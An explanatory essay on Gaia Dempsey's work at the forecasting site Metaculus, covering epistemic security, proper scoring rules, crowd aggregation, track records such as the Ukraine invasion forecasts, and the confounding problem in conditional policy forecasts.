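# Gaia Dempsey on epistemic security and collective sensemaking in the age of AI

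## Gaia Dempsey, Metaculus and the idea of epistemic security

Gaia Dempsey is a technology entrepreneur who until April 2024 was chief executive of Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the chances of future events. She argued that people form better beliefs and make better decisions when they publish forecasts and check them against what happens. She called the shared tools that make this possible "epistemic infrastructure". Her argument is part of a wider discussion of epistemic security, meaning how well a society's ways of producing, sharing and judging information withstand interference and failure. It is also relevant to collective sensemaking, in which many people work out together what is happening and what it means.

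Dempsey came to forecasting from augmented reality. The Org's career profile, *Gaia Dempsey*, lists her as a co-founder of DAQRI, a company in that field, and as the founder of the research consultancy 7th Future. The scientists behind Metaculus recruited her in 2019, according to the podcast Global Guessing, whose interview notes describe "human augmentation" as the link between her two careers. She advised the company and then led its pandemic project. Metaculus's announcement of her as chief executive is undated. She was still a consultant in May 2020, when she and the Metaculus co-founders Anthony Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin wrote *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis* for Scientific American, and by March 2021 she was reporting to a funder on the company's behalf, so she was probably appointed between those months. Deger Turan succeeded her in April 2024. *Vehbi Deger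 Turan*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists the new chief executive's previous post as president of the AI Objectives Institute.

Her public record on forecasting is small, consisting mainly of the 2020 opinion piece, two grant reports from 2021, two chief executive's letters, the podcast and an interview with FAS, a policy research organisation. These are short pieces by an executive with a product to explain. Most had a practical purpose, such as accounting for a grant or recruiting entrants for a tournament, and none sets out a full theory. No writing or talk of hers on the subject since April 2024 has come to light. me.sh's *Gaia Dempsey*, an undated profile, lists her as a board member and special adviser at Metaculus and a board member of the Effective Institutions Project.

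### What a forecasting platform does

On a forecasting platform, people give probabilities for future events, and the site combines their forecasts and scores everyone once the outcomes are known. This works only if the questions can later be settled. In *Metaculus Futures*, Dempsey (2021) explained an example question, which asked how many countries would enlarge their nuclear arsenals by at least 10% by 2024. It came from a tournament on nuclear risk that Metaculus was running with the think tank Rethink Priorities.

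Put that way, the question is still too vague to score, because governments rarely publish reliable counts of their warheads and two honest people could disagree about the answer. To address this, the question page listed FAS's estimate for each nuclear state and named FAS as the source that would decide the outcome. FAS estimated at the time that China had 350 warheads, so China would count towards the total if that estimate rose by 35.

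The next step is research. One forecaster had posted a link to a *Washington Post* report that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert. If every silo held a warhead, China would easily clear the 10% line. But the report also quoted a US analyst who saw a good chance of a shell game, in which China would scatter a small number of warheads among many silos. A forecaster had to judge how likely the silos were to add 35 warheads anyway, make a similar judgement about every other nuclear state, and then enter a forecast. Because the answer is a number of countries, the forecast spreads probability over the possible numbers, whereas a yes-or-no question needs only a single figure, such as 70%.

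The site combines individual forecasts into an aggregate and updates it as people change their minds. The Scientific American piece gives an example from the first months of the pandemic, when the median forecast for the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide was 622 million. Forecasters saw a 25% chance of fewer than 210 million and a 25% chance of more than 1.6 billion. That range could be as useful to a health ministry as the median, because a plan that works only at 600 million cases is a poor one when the plausible totals differ by a factor of about eight.

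The last step is resolution, when the platform settles the question by its stated rule. For the warhead question, which was still open when Dempsey was writing in June 2021, that means looking up the FAS figures at the deadline, counting the countries whose arsenals have grown by 10%, and entering the number. The platform can then score each forecaster, and the scores build up into a track record. Forecasters are predicting FAS's published estimates, which may differ from the actual number of warheads. If China hid 100 warheads and FAS missed them, a forecaster who had correctly guessed that they existed would get a worse score for it.

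### Epistemic security and the rising threshold

Much of the recent work on epistemic security comes from Elizabeth Seger, a researcher formerly at the Centre for the Governance of AI and now at the British think tank Demos. Seger's December 2022 article, *Exploring epistemic security*, defines the term by analogy with financial security, as keeping knowledge safe rather than money. The article separates a society's ability to produce and spread true information from its members' ability to tell that information from falsehood. Seger considers the world more secure than ever in the first respect, because scientists make discoveries faster than before and people can read about them anywhere on their phones, but sees a problem in the second.

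Seger's explanation starts with the shortcuts people use when they have little time to decide what to believe. They tend to accept what seems popular and what those close to them believe. These habits usually work well enough, but an adversary can exploit them. A few people with a network of automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, and a faked video can show a trusted figure saying things they never said. The existence of fakes also lets people dismiss genuine evidence. Seger cites a Malaysian cabinet minister who was cleared with the help of claims that a video was faked. Harm can also occur without an adversary. In 2017, two men shouting at each other on a platform at Oxford Circus station in London set off a stampede after false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter among a public already nervous about terrorism.

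Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, a paper in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risk, defines epistemic security as the resilience of a society's "social epistemic systems" to harmful interference. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, and a cause area is a field of work that competes for funding and talent.) The paper's examples of threats include foreign influence operations, the loss of trust in expertise and extreme polarisation. Seger grants that the present situation may not be especially dire and that the threats may not get much worse, but argues for concern because the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces is rising.

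In this argument, a society can fall short of the epistemic security it needs because the need grows, even if the level it has stays the same. A few officials whom residents know can persuade a town to clear its streets before a flood. A pandemic requires millions of people to accept the same advice for months from people they have never met, while much of what they read contradicts it. A society that handled the flood well could fail to handle the pandemic even if its people had not become more gullible.

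This makes the argument stronger in one way, because it no longer depends on the contested claim that people are more misinformed than they used to be. It depends instead on the claim that crises now require more coordination and trust than they did, which needs its own support. The 2022 article cites COVID-19, when rumours about cures and masks helped to split the public response. That is good evidence of a shortfall in one severe crisis, but it cannot show a trend. Such a threshold is also hard to measure, because a society mostly learns where it was after failing to reach it.

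Seger's later work has moved towards emergency planning. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes workshops in September 2025 at which Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts to work through four invented crises. In one, hostile states gradually wear down confidence in British banks, small but real thefts from accounts then look like proof of a cover-up, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures help to cause a bank run. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. The experts drew seven areas for government action from the scenarios, none of which is forecasting: local news, media literacy, ways of proving where content came from, cybersecurity, the management of AI risks, crisis protocols for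 online platforms, and the state's own preparedness.

### Epistemic infrastructure

In a September 2022 letter, which Metaculus published to mark its millionth prediction, Dempsey restated the mission she had announced that May: to build "epistemic infrastructure" with which people around the world can "model, understand, predict, and navigate" their most important and complex challenges. The word "infrastructure" fits this ambition because the aggregate forecasts were meant to serve officials, charities and members of the public who would never enter a forecast themselves, just as roads serve people who have no interest in building them.

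The letter also announced that Metaculus had become a public benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. Metaculus promised to foster the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers, to inform the decisions of organisations that serve the public good, and to widen public access to forecasts of public interest. It would report on these three commitments every year. None of them mentions accuracy, so a company could in principle keep all three with mediocre forecasts, provided they were open to everyone and widely consulted. The letter does promise, among the company's activities, to keep a record of accuracy for each forecaster and for the community as a whole.

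The new status settled what kind of organization Metaculus was, which had still been unclear in 2021. That year Dempsey described it as a "social enterprise" and was trying out business ideas alongside the charitable work, including a tournament to find out whether crowd forecasts could guide stock-market trades. By 2022, philanthropy was paying for much more of the growth. Dempsey's letter of January 2023, *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, records a $5.5 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2022 and the change of legal form shortly afterwards.

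Metaculus gave most of its attention to biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. The September letter announced a dedicated team for AI. These subjects overlap heavily with the catastrophic risks that concern Seger. Ordinary experience teaches people little about them, because the worst events are rare or have never happened, so outsiders have few ways to tell whether a confident expert is reliable. Metaculus kept a similar focus after Dempsey's tenure. *Forecasting for a complex world*, the site's home page in 2025, shows nearly the same four areas, with global health and pandemics in place of biosecurity.

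### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Dempsey explained the reasoning behind the mission most clearly in FAS's *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, an undated interview from shortly before a tournament on climate policy. When the interviewer remarked that forecasting can look like crystal-ball gazing, Dempsey answered that scientists trust a theory more when it correctly predicts the result of an experiment. She called this agreement between prediction and result the "gold standard" for accepting any explanation. She saw Metaculus as applying the same standard to society and public policy.

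If trust depends on predictive accuracy, an analyst's job title earns none. Dempsey described the platform as a network of "citizen scientists" that gives credence to analysis for its accuracy. The 2020 opinion piece was milder, arguing that predictions should not be left to pundits and the credentialed. It still recommended giving extra weight to forecasters with expertise in the subject as well as to those with strong records, whereas in the FAS interview only the record counts.

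The analogy with experiment partly holds. A forecaster who must name a probability before the event cannot reinterpret the claim afterwards, a test most political commentary never faces. But the analogy is looser than Dempsey allowed. An experimenter can hold conditions steady and repeat the trial, whereas the years from 2021 to 2024 happened once. More seriously, a physicist's prediction follows from a theory, so its success is evidence for the theory, while a Metaculus forecast is only a number and can be right for bad reasons. If two people gave the same high probability that exactly one country would cross the 10% line, one after studying Chinese silo construction and the other on a hunch, they would receive the same score. Over hundreds of questions, forecasters who study the evidence should outscore those who guess, but their record would justify trust in them as forecasters without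 showing which explanation of Chinese nuclear policy is correct.

Dempsey's programme partly addressed this difficulty. She urged forecasters to share their reasoning, and in 2022 the company's journal published 40 essays that each tied an argument to predictions that could prove it wrong. This comes closer to the scientific model, because readers can see which explanation would be undermined if the predictions failed.

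### Where the two ideas meet

The phrase "epistemic security" appears in neither the September 2022 letter nor the FAS interview. It became attached to Metaculus under her successor, in the title of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode with Turan, *Scaling Superforecasting*. Dempsey's work is nonetheless related to the idea. Seger describes the goal of work on epistemic security as making disinformation harder to spread, while making it easier for everyone else to find and recognise information good enough to act on. Dempsey's infrastructure addresses the second half of that goal. Somebody who cannot judge five rival experts on Russian strategy can at least look up which of them has been right before, which is a better shortcut than counting how many people on social media agree.

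Seger also counts scanning for new dangers as part of crisis management, and Metaculus did this kind of work. In 2022 it ran an early-warning project on whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and it opened questions on mpox that May, when clusters of infection appeared in several countries and data were sparse. Dempsey reports that a partner project, Improve the News, embedded Metaculus forecasts in more than 800 news articles, so they also reached people who had not looked for them.

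Her idea is narrower because it barely addresses adversaries. The September letter does not discuss bots, deepfakes or influence campaigns. Its aim is to produce good judgements, while most of Seger's seven areas aim to keep bad information from doing harm. The gap shows in the cases that worry Seger most. After a killing in Southport, England, in 2024, official reporting was slow, and false stories about the attacker's identity spread in its absence before riots broke out. The attacker's identity was already a settled fact, so prompt, credible reporting would have answered the question better than any probability could. Speed is also a limit. Metaculus opened its tournament on the Ukraine war 48 hours after the invasion, which is quick for a forecasting platform, but the bank run in the Demos scenario takes a single afternoon.

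Good forecasts also have to reach people who can use them, a problem Metaculus acknowledged under Turan. In the post *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Chevalier, a member of the company's staff, concedes that newcomers do not know what to do with a 75% forecast. Chevalier also writes that forecasts must be robust to manipulation to be trustworthy, which presents adversaries as a concern for the company more openly than Dempsey's letters had.

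Forecasting platforms, in turn, depend on sources that people trust. The warhead question worked only because forecasters with very different views of China would all accept FAS's count. Questions about a pandemic can be settled only if health agencies publish honest case numbers. If such sources disappear, or half the public stops believing them, a platform can't settle its questions, and its track records lose their meaning for the people who most need persuading.

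## How scores and track records are meant to earn trust in a forecast

Dempsey argues that analysts should earn trust by being accurate, whatever their title, which requires that readers can see who is accurate. Metaculus scored its forecasters for this purpose and, in her account, also gave those with good records more weight in the aggregate forecast. She told FAS that this structure resembles a neural network, with scores and prizes as the rewards, and that its design should make it more accurate over time.

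### Why honesty pays

A badly designed scoring rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a site scored each forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect 0.58 points from saying 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.70 points from saying 100%, so they would do best to claim a certainty they don't have. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

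Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores zero, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Someone who believes an event has probability p, but states q, expects a score of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is zero only when q equals p, where the expression reaches its maximum. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects a score of about −0.61 from saying 70% and about −0.93 from saying 95%. The 95% forecast scores better if the event happens (−0.05 against −0.36) but much worse if it doesn't (−3.00 against −1.20).

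The penalty for being wrong grows steeply as a forecast approaches certainty. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus chose the rule partly because it wants to forecast "consequential tail events", meaning unlikely outcomes with major consequences. A forecaster who rates such an event as nearly impossible loses many points if it happens.

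In late 2023, while Dempsey was chief executive, Metaculus replaced its old points with two scores built on this rule. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The Peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. It is the average gap between their logarithmic score and each of the others', multiplied by 100. If three people give 80%, 60% and 20% to an event that happens, their Peer scores are about +84, +41 and −124. One leaderboard adds up Baseline scores, which favours people who forecast on many questions. Another averages Peer scores, so someone with fewer, well-researched forecasts can still rank highly. Metaculus also began awarding medals for comments, based on upvotes, and for questions, based on how many forecasters they attract. These medals measure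 popularity, so evidence of accuracy has to come from the Baseline and Peer leaderboards.

Under tournament rules that Metaculus introduced in March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize pool depends on the square of their summed Peer scores, and a negative sum earns nothing. Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, but it also makes gambling more attractive, because an excellent result earns more than proportionally while a terrible one loses no more money than a mediocre one. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, where luck averages out. In a short tournament, or one whose questions all depend on the same event, exaggerated forecasts could still raise a forecaster's expected winnings.

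### Whether errors cancel

Dempsey said that Metaculus aggregates "statistically independent forecasts" and that "errors cancel each other out". They cancel only as far as the forecasts really are independent. If n forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the average correlation between their errors is r, then the variance of the error in their mean forecast is

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If 100 forecasters are each typically 15 percentage points away from the best available probability, and their errors are independent (r = 0), their average is typically off by 1.5 points. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.2, the average is typically off by about 6.8 points, slightly worse than the average of five independent forecasters. With 1,000 such forecasters, the error is still 6.7 points, because averaging doesn't reduce the part of the error they share.

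Metaculus forecasters are not independent in this sense. They read much of the same news, and they can see and copy the current aggregate for most of a question's life. The site hides it for a time after a question opens so that the earliest guesses don't anchor later ones and, according to Metaculus' tournament rules, so that forecasters can't "piggy-back" on others' work. Sharing reasoning, which Dempsey encouraged, spreads both good evidence and mistakes, so it can improve each forecaster while making the crowd less independent. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, individual biases generally balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", a condition Dempsey left out.

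Combining forecasts helps in practice. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions with known outcomes, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. But the medians did not outperform a simple algorithm that extended existing trends.

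Larger crowds seem to add little accuracy. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* analyzed 1,374 resolved Metaculus questions and found a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters and the size of the error. Forecasters making similar errors would produce that pattern, although the questions that draw crowds may also differ in difficulty.

Averaging forecasts can also waste information. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would be at 84%. If the two had read the same article instead, 70% would be right. For this reason, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) expect simple averaging to be enough when forecasters disagree because of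 random error, and more complex methods to do better when they have different information.

### Extra weight for better forecasters

Metaculus used a more complex method to produce its combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. Dempsey told FAS that the algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with a record of accuracy, as a way of "controlling for cognitive biases" across the crowd. The algorithm also pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which makes sense when forecasters have different evidence.

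The company retired this forecast in November 2024, seven months after Dempsey stepped down. Metaculus now relies on the Community Prediction, a simpler aggregate that had long existed alongside it. This is the median of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. A good record still earns a forecaster medals and prizes, but it doesn't give their forecasts extra weight in the public number. Chevalier later described the company's plans, which included a new aggregation method that would be "simple, legible, accurate, and robust to manipulation and noise".

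Readers lost little accuracy on average. Metaculus compared the two forecasts by Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted forecast scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108, which is about the difference between forecasting 32.7% and 32.9% for an event that doesn't happen. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives figures from March 2023 that cover the whole time each question was open. There the gap is somewhat wider, at 0.120 against 0.126, and much wider on some topics, including AI.

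*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, tested whether listening only to the best forecasters improves on the full crowd. It used 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each and, for every question, calculated the median forecast of the 5 to 30 people with the highest reputations beforehand. These groups never clearly beat the full crowd. The top five did worse than everyone else combined, and dropping the lowest-rated forecasters also made the crowd slightly less accurate. The weighted forecast beat the plain median in most comparisons, so the track records held some useful information.

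The test has limits, since the reputation measure tended to penalise people who joined a question late, and a large crowd has an advantage over a small group simply because someone is always updating. Still, the results weaken the idea that a reader can look up who has been right before and follow them. On Metaculus, past accuracy was useful for slightly adjusting the crowd's forecast, but it was a poor reason to ignore that forecast.

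### The published record

Metaculus makes its strongest claims for its aggregate forecast, the Community Prediction. *Less Noise, More Truth*, a page promoting the platform, reports that events the Community Prediction gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It also reports that the Community Prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile of a large public forecasting contest in 2023 and in the 97.7th in 2024. The contest results are more informative than the calibration figure because everyone faced the same questions. Calibration alone proves little, because if 40% of a site's questions resolve as yes, a forecaster who answers 40% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. Those forecasts would be useless because they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

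The score also depends on when forecasts are measured. In March 2023 the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 over the whole time questions were open. But the site's track record page showed the score at the moment of resolution by default. One reader of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a figure of 0.092 there and asked whether something had changed. Forecasters know much more on the last day than they did months earlier, so 0.126 is the better guide for anyone who has to act in advance. The worst miss at resolution was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

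Newer questions had slightly better scores than older ones (the correlation between publication date and error was −0.14). That fits Dempsey's expectation that the system would improve with time, but scores would also improve if the newer questions were easier.

### The invasion of Ukraine

FAS wrote in its introduction to an interview with Dempsey that the Metaculus community "correctly predicted" the outbreak of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A probability can't be correct in the way a yes-or-no answer can, so the claim depends on how high the forecast was and when it was made. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists five forecasts from before the invasion on 24 February, and Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*, a blog post from the first days of the war, gives two more. The last column shows each forecast's logarithmic score. A forecast of 50% would score −0.69.

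| Date | Chance of invasion in 2022 | Source | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | Metaculus | −1.05 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | Metaculus | −0.65 |
| 31 January | 44% | Astral Codex Ten | −0.82 |
| 2 February | 49% | Astral Codex Ten | −0.71 |
| 12 February | 65% | Metaculus | −0.43 |
| 19 February | 75% | Metaculus | −0.29 |
| 22 February | 89% | Metaculus | −0.12 |

Metaculus described its forecast as "steadily increasing", but it fell back below 50% in late January, less than four weeks before the invasion. FAS's claim is fair for the last two weeks but generous for the two months before. In those last two weeks, the public evidence was also strong. When Metaculus published *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* in the final week, President Biden had just said he was convinced Russia had decided to attack, and at least 34 countries had told their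 citizens to leave. The unweighted median forecast was then 79%, while the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with better track records, was 65%. The weighting made the forecast less accurate on this question, but one question can't settle which method is better.

Metaculus still compared well with other sources. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, was at 36% on 14 February. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus also looked good beside Good Judgment's superforecasters, though differently worded questions could explain the gap. Some individuals did better than Metaculus. The commentator Richard Hanania gave 65% on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49%.

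The same community did much worse at forecasting whether Kyiv would fall. On the first day of the war it put the chance of that happening by 1 April as high as 90%, and a few days later its forecast was still 69%. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) reported a drop from 14% to 2% in the week or so before 22 March. Forecasters were right to change their minds as Ukraine held out, but the first day's forecast shows that a large crowd can share a mistake. Hanania, who had expected far less resistance, made the same one.

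Metaculus does not score questions whose outcomes it cannot determine. This protects forecasters, but the track record then omits some of the hardest questions, where events were most confused. For example, Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. It seemed likely that they had done so in February, but no evidence settled the matter, so Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" and nobody received a score. Keeping it open would have been unfair, because it could then only have resolved as yes.

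### Whether accuracy earns trust

People don't necessarily trust the forecasters whom a proper scoring rule would reward. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a summary of research by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince, reports that consumers trust a forecaster more for giving an event a higher probability. Consumers took the higher number as a sign of confidence and deeper analysis. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely but says 95% would therefore gain credibility with the public, even though the exaggeration would lower their score on Metaculus on average.

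McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, ran an experiment with paid incentives and found that past performance affected a forecaster's credibility, but that people gave too much weight to the most recent results, especially poor ones. A platform with ten good years could therefore lose much of its standing after one conspicuous miss. Both studies come from other settings, consumer behaviour and central banking, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers or officials would treat Metaculus.

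The company came to doubt that scores were enough. Chevalier argues that people outside forecasting need to examine the assumptions and deductions behind a number before they trust it, just as nobody would trust a scientific article that gave results without methods. Dempsey put more emphasis on accuracy, although she too asked forecasters to explain their reasoning. FAS's introduction illustrates the problem, since it offered readers interested in policy one famous success, with no probabilities, dates or calibration figures.

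### Rare and distant events

A reader who does trust the record still has to decide how far that trust should extend. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of an attack over a century is about 63% on the first forecast and 10% on the second. Yet each year without an attack favours the second forecaster by only 0.009 points on the logarithmic score, while an attack would favour the first by 2.3, so it would take about 250 years without an attack to offset a single one. Ten years without an attack reveal very little, since even the first forecaster would have given that outcome a 90% chance.

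Distant events are also difficult because few forecasts about them have come due. In March 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved questions for which forecasts made five years ahead could be scored. Comparing scores across time ranges can also mislead. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, forecasts on the website PredictionBook had a better Brier score at more than five years (0.140) than at less than one (0.162), probably because the long-range questions were easier. According to the same analysis, long-range forecasts also tend to fail together. The pandemic, for instance, would have upset predictions made in 2015 on many apparently unrelated subjects.

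Tetlock and colleagues had a rare chance to check long-range forecasts, which experts and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range, so short-range results did carry some information about the longer term. Tetlock and colleagues stress that their samples were small and their measures of expertise crude. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, which makes the results a poor guide to sudden catastrophes.

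The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, measured on the resolved questions, with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters tended to give neither higher nor lower estimates than inaccurate ones. Skill at short-range forecasting may still help people judge these risks, but readers could not use accuracy in this group to choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

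## How conditional forecasts are meant to inform public decisions

A minister deciding whether to subsidise electric cars needs to know how many more people would buy one because of the subsidy, and even an accurate forecast of total sales doesn't show that. Dempsey's most concrete proposal for institutions was to use conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome assuming that some other event does or does not happen. Forecasters would estimate the outcome with and without the policy, and policymakers would get the difference, which she called the "delta". She told FAS that the method would make the relative expected value of different policies "unmistakably clear".

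### The Climate Tipping Points Tournament

Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) tried the idea in the Climate Tipping Points Tournament, which opened on 27 January 2023. A positive tipping point is a level of adoption beyond which a clean technology spreads without further help, because new buyers bring costs down, which attracts more buyers. Dempsey credited researchers at the University of Exeter with identifying such points. The FAS policy memo *Leveraging Positive Tipping Points to Accelerate Decarbonization* cites research that puts the threshold between 10% and 40% adoption for past technologies. Its main example is Norway, where electric cars reached 88% of new sales in 2022 and kept gaining market share after the government introduced new taxes on them.

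The tournament dealt with zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs), which are mostly electric cars. Its first round had about 14 groups of questions on trends, such as the ZEV share of US car sales in various years up to 2035. The second round, which began on 16 March according to Metaculus' *Climate Tipping Points Round 2* (2023), had 26 questions and introduced the conditional forecasts. A team of Pro Forecasters, picked by Metaculus for their forecasting records, also made forecasts separately from the public, according to Metaculus' launch announcement (2023).

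Few people answered the conditional questions. RyanBeck's (2023) trend question, *What will be the percent of light vehicles sold*, drew 53 forecasters. Only ten answered Metaculus' *Conditional on the number of states adopting ZEV mandates* (2023), which asked what share of US sales in 2030 would be zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs), depending on how many states required carmakers to sell them. The medians were 50.1% and 29.3%, presumably with the higher figure for more mandates. Sixteen people answered a similar question about petrol prices, Metaculus' *Conditional on gas prices, what will be the percent of light vehicles*. They expected a share of 41.4% if the price was above $3.30 and 31.1% if it wasn't.

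The prizes gave forecasters little reason to work hard on these numbers. Metaculus' *Climate Tipping Points* (2023) sets aside $2,500 for accuracy, but only on questions that resolve before March 2027, and the conditional questions about 2030 sales resolve in 2031. Another $2,500 was for comments on the second-round questions, but the petrol question has only one comment.

*Systems Thinking in Climate* (Goldman 2023) reported that the tournament was "already yielding keen insights" and that FAS planned a series of memos to turn them into policy recommendations. In *New Growth*, FAS staff member Brouns used the crowd's forecast that the US electric vehicle industry would employ about 500,000 people in 2035, and argued for a somewhat higher figure. That was an ordinary forecast that did not compare policies. There is no known record of an official using the conditional forecasts.

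### What the difference measures

The difference between two conditional forecasts can be far larger than the effect of the policy, even when both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for electric cars to help reach a sales target. A good and a bad economy are equally likely. The government adopts the subsidy 80% of the time in a good economy, when it has money to spend, and 20% of the time in a bad one. Without the subsidy, the chance of reaching the target is 60% in a good economy and 20% in a bad one. The subsidy adds 5 percentage points in either economy.

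If the government adopts the subsidy, the economy is probably good, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 25% = 57%. If it doesn't, the economy is probably bad, and the chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. Policymakers would see a gap of 29 points for a subsidy that is worth 5. The gap is made up as follows:

gap = effect of the policy + (0.8 − 0.2) × (60 − 20) = 5 + 24.

The extra 24 points come from the economy, which is a confounding factor because it influences both the decision and the outcome. A subsidy that lowered the chance of success by 5 points would appear to raise it by 19. Confounding can also hide a benefit. If the government used the same helpful subsidy mainly as a rescue measure, in 80% of bad economies and 20% of good ones, the forecast chance of success would be 33% with the subsidy and 52% without it.

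Better forecasters would still report this misleading gap, because 57% and 28% are the correct answers to the questions asked. To show the subsidy's real effect, a forecaster would have to answer 45% and 40%, the averages across good and bad economies. They would expect a worse score for doing so, because a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving their honest probabilities for the questions asked.

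Critics of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have made this argument for years. They have mostly directed it at futarchy, a proposal to let such markets choose policies. An early example, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, uses the 2016 US presidential election to show how a society that followed its markets could make the wrong choice. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight compares conditional markets to observational studies in medicine. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it have lower death rates, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, so researchers run randomised trials to find out what the vitamin itself does.

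The same doubt applies to the 21-point gap for state mandates. States are more likely to require ZEVs where voters already want them, and a country where many states require them probably has other policies that favour ZEVs too. Some of the gap would exist even if mandates had no effect, and the forecasts don't show how much. The petrol question also has a problem of reverse causality, because strong sales of electric cars would reduce demand for petrol and could lower its price. Metaculus knew about these difficulties, and the tournament's rules promised higher marks to comments that estimated the effect of confounding or reverse causality on a forecast. Dempsey did not mention either problem in the FAS interview.

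A policy's expected value depends on its cost and how far it cuts emissions, as well as its effect on car sales. *Simulating Trump EV Policy Change Impacts* (2026), a simulation published by Harvard's Salata Institute, comes closer to what Dempsey promised. It estimates that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 law that removed federal tax credits for electric cars, cuts their projected share of new sales in 2030 from 48.0% to 39.4%. Because the model changes only this policy, the 8.6-point gap is the law's effect, if the model is right. The simulation also compares the public money each cut would save with the electric car sales it would lose. In the model, ending California's right to set stricter emissions rules would matter little if other policies stayed in place, but a good deal if they were removed. A single pair of conditional forecasts would not separate these two cases.

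Crowds may still be useful where nobody has built such a model. Philipp Schoenegger, a Pro Forecaster in the tournament, thought a crowd might do worse than a highly specialised model on the model's subject but would win on "pretty much everything else", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Specialised models exist for electric car sales.

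### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to ask about the confounding factor directly. If forecasters gave separate answers for good and bad economies, they would say 65% with the subsidy and 60% without it in a good economy, and 25% and 20% in a bad one, which would show the 5-point effect. But this requires four forecasts instead of two, and the number doubles with each further yes-or-no factor. Five factors would require 64 forecasts, which is a lot for a site where ten people answered the question about mandates. The method also works only for factors that somebody has thought of, and they have to be measured before the decision. A subsidy might itself improve the economy, and holding the economy fixed would then hide part of the subsidy's benefit.

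Random assignment deals even with factors nobody has thought of. One version comes up in the discussion of *No, Futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it is a sign of.) Officials roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, they choose at random and the bets count. Otherwise, they decide as usual and all bets are void. Forecasters then have to consider what the policy would do if chance had picked it, and in the subsidy example they would answer 45% and 40%. The scheme requires a government to let chance settle one decision in 20, which is hard to imagine for a national tax credit, and forecasters would go unrewarded 19 times out of 20. The decision-maker also has to agree to it. One participant in the discussion wanted to know the odds of winning if Apple sued, but had no way to make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

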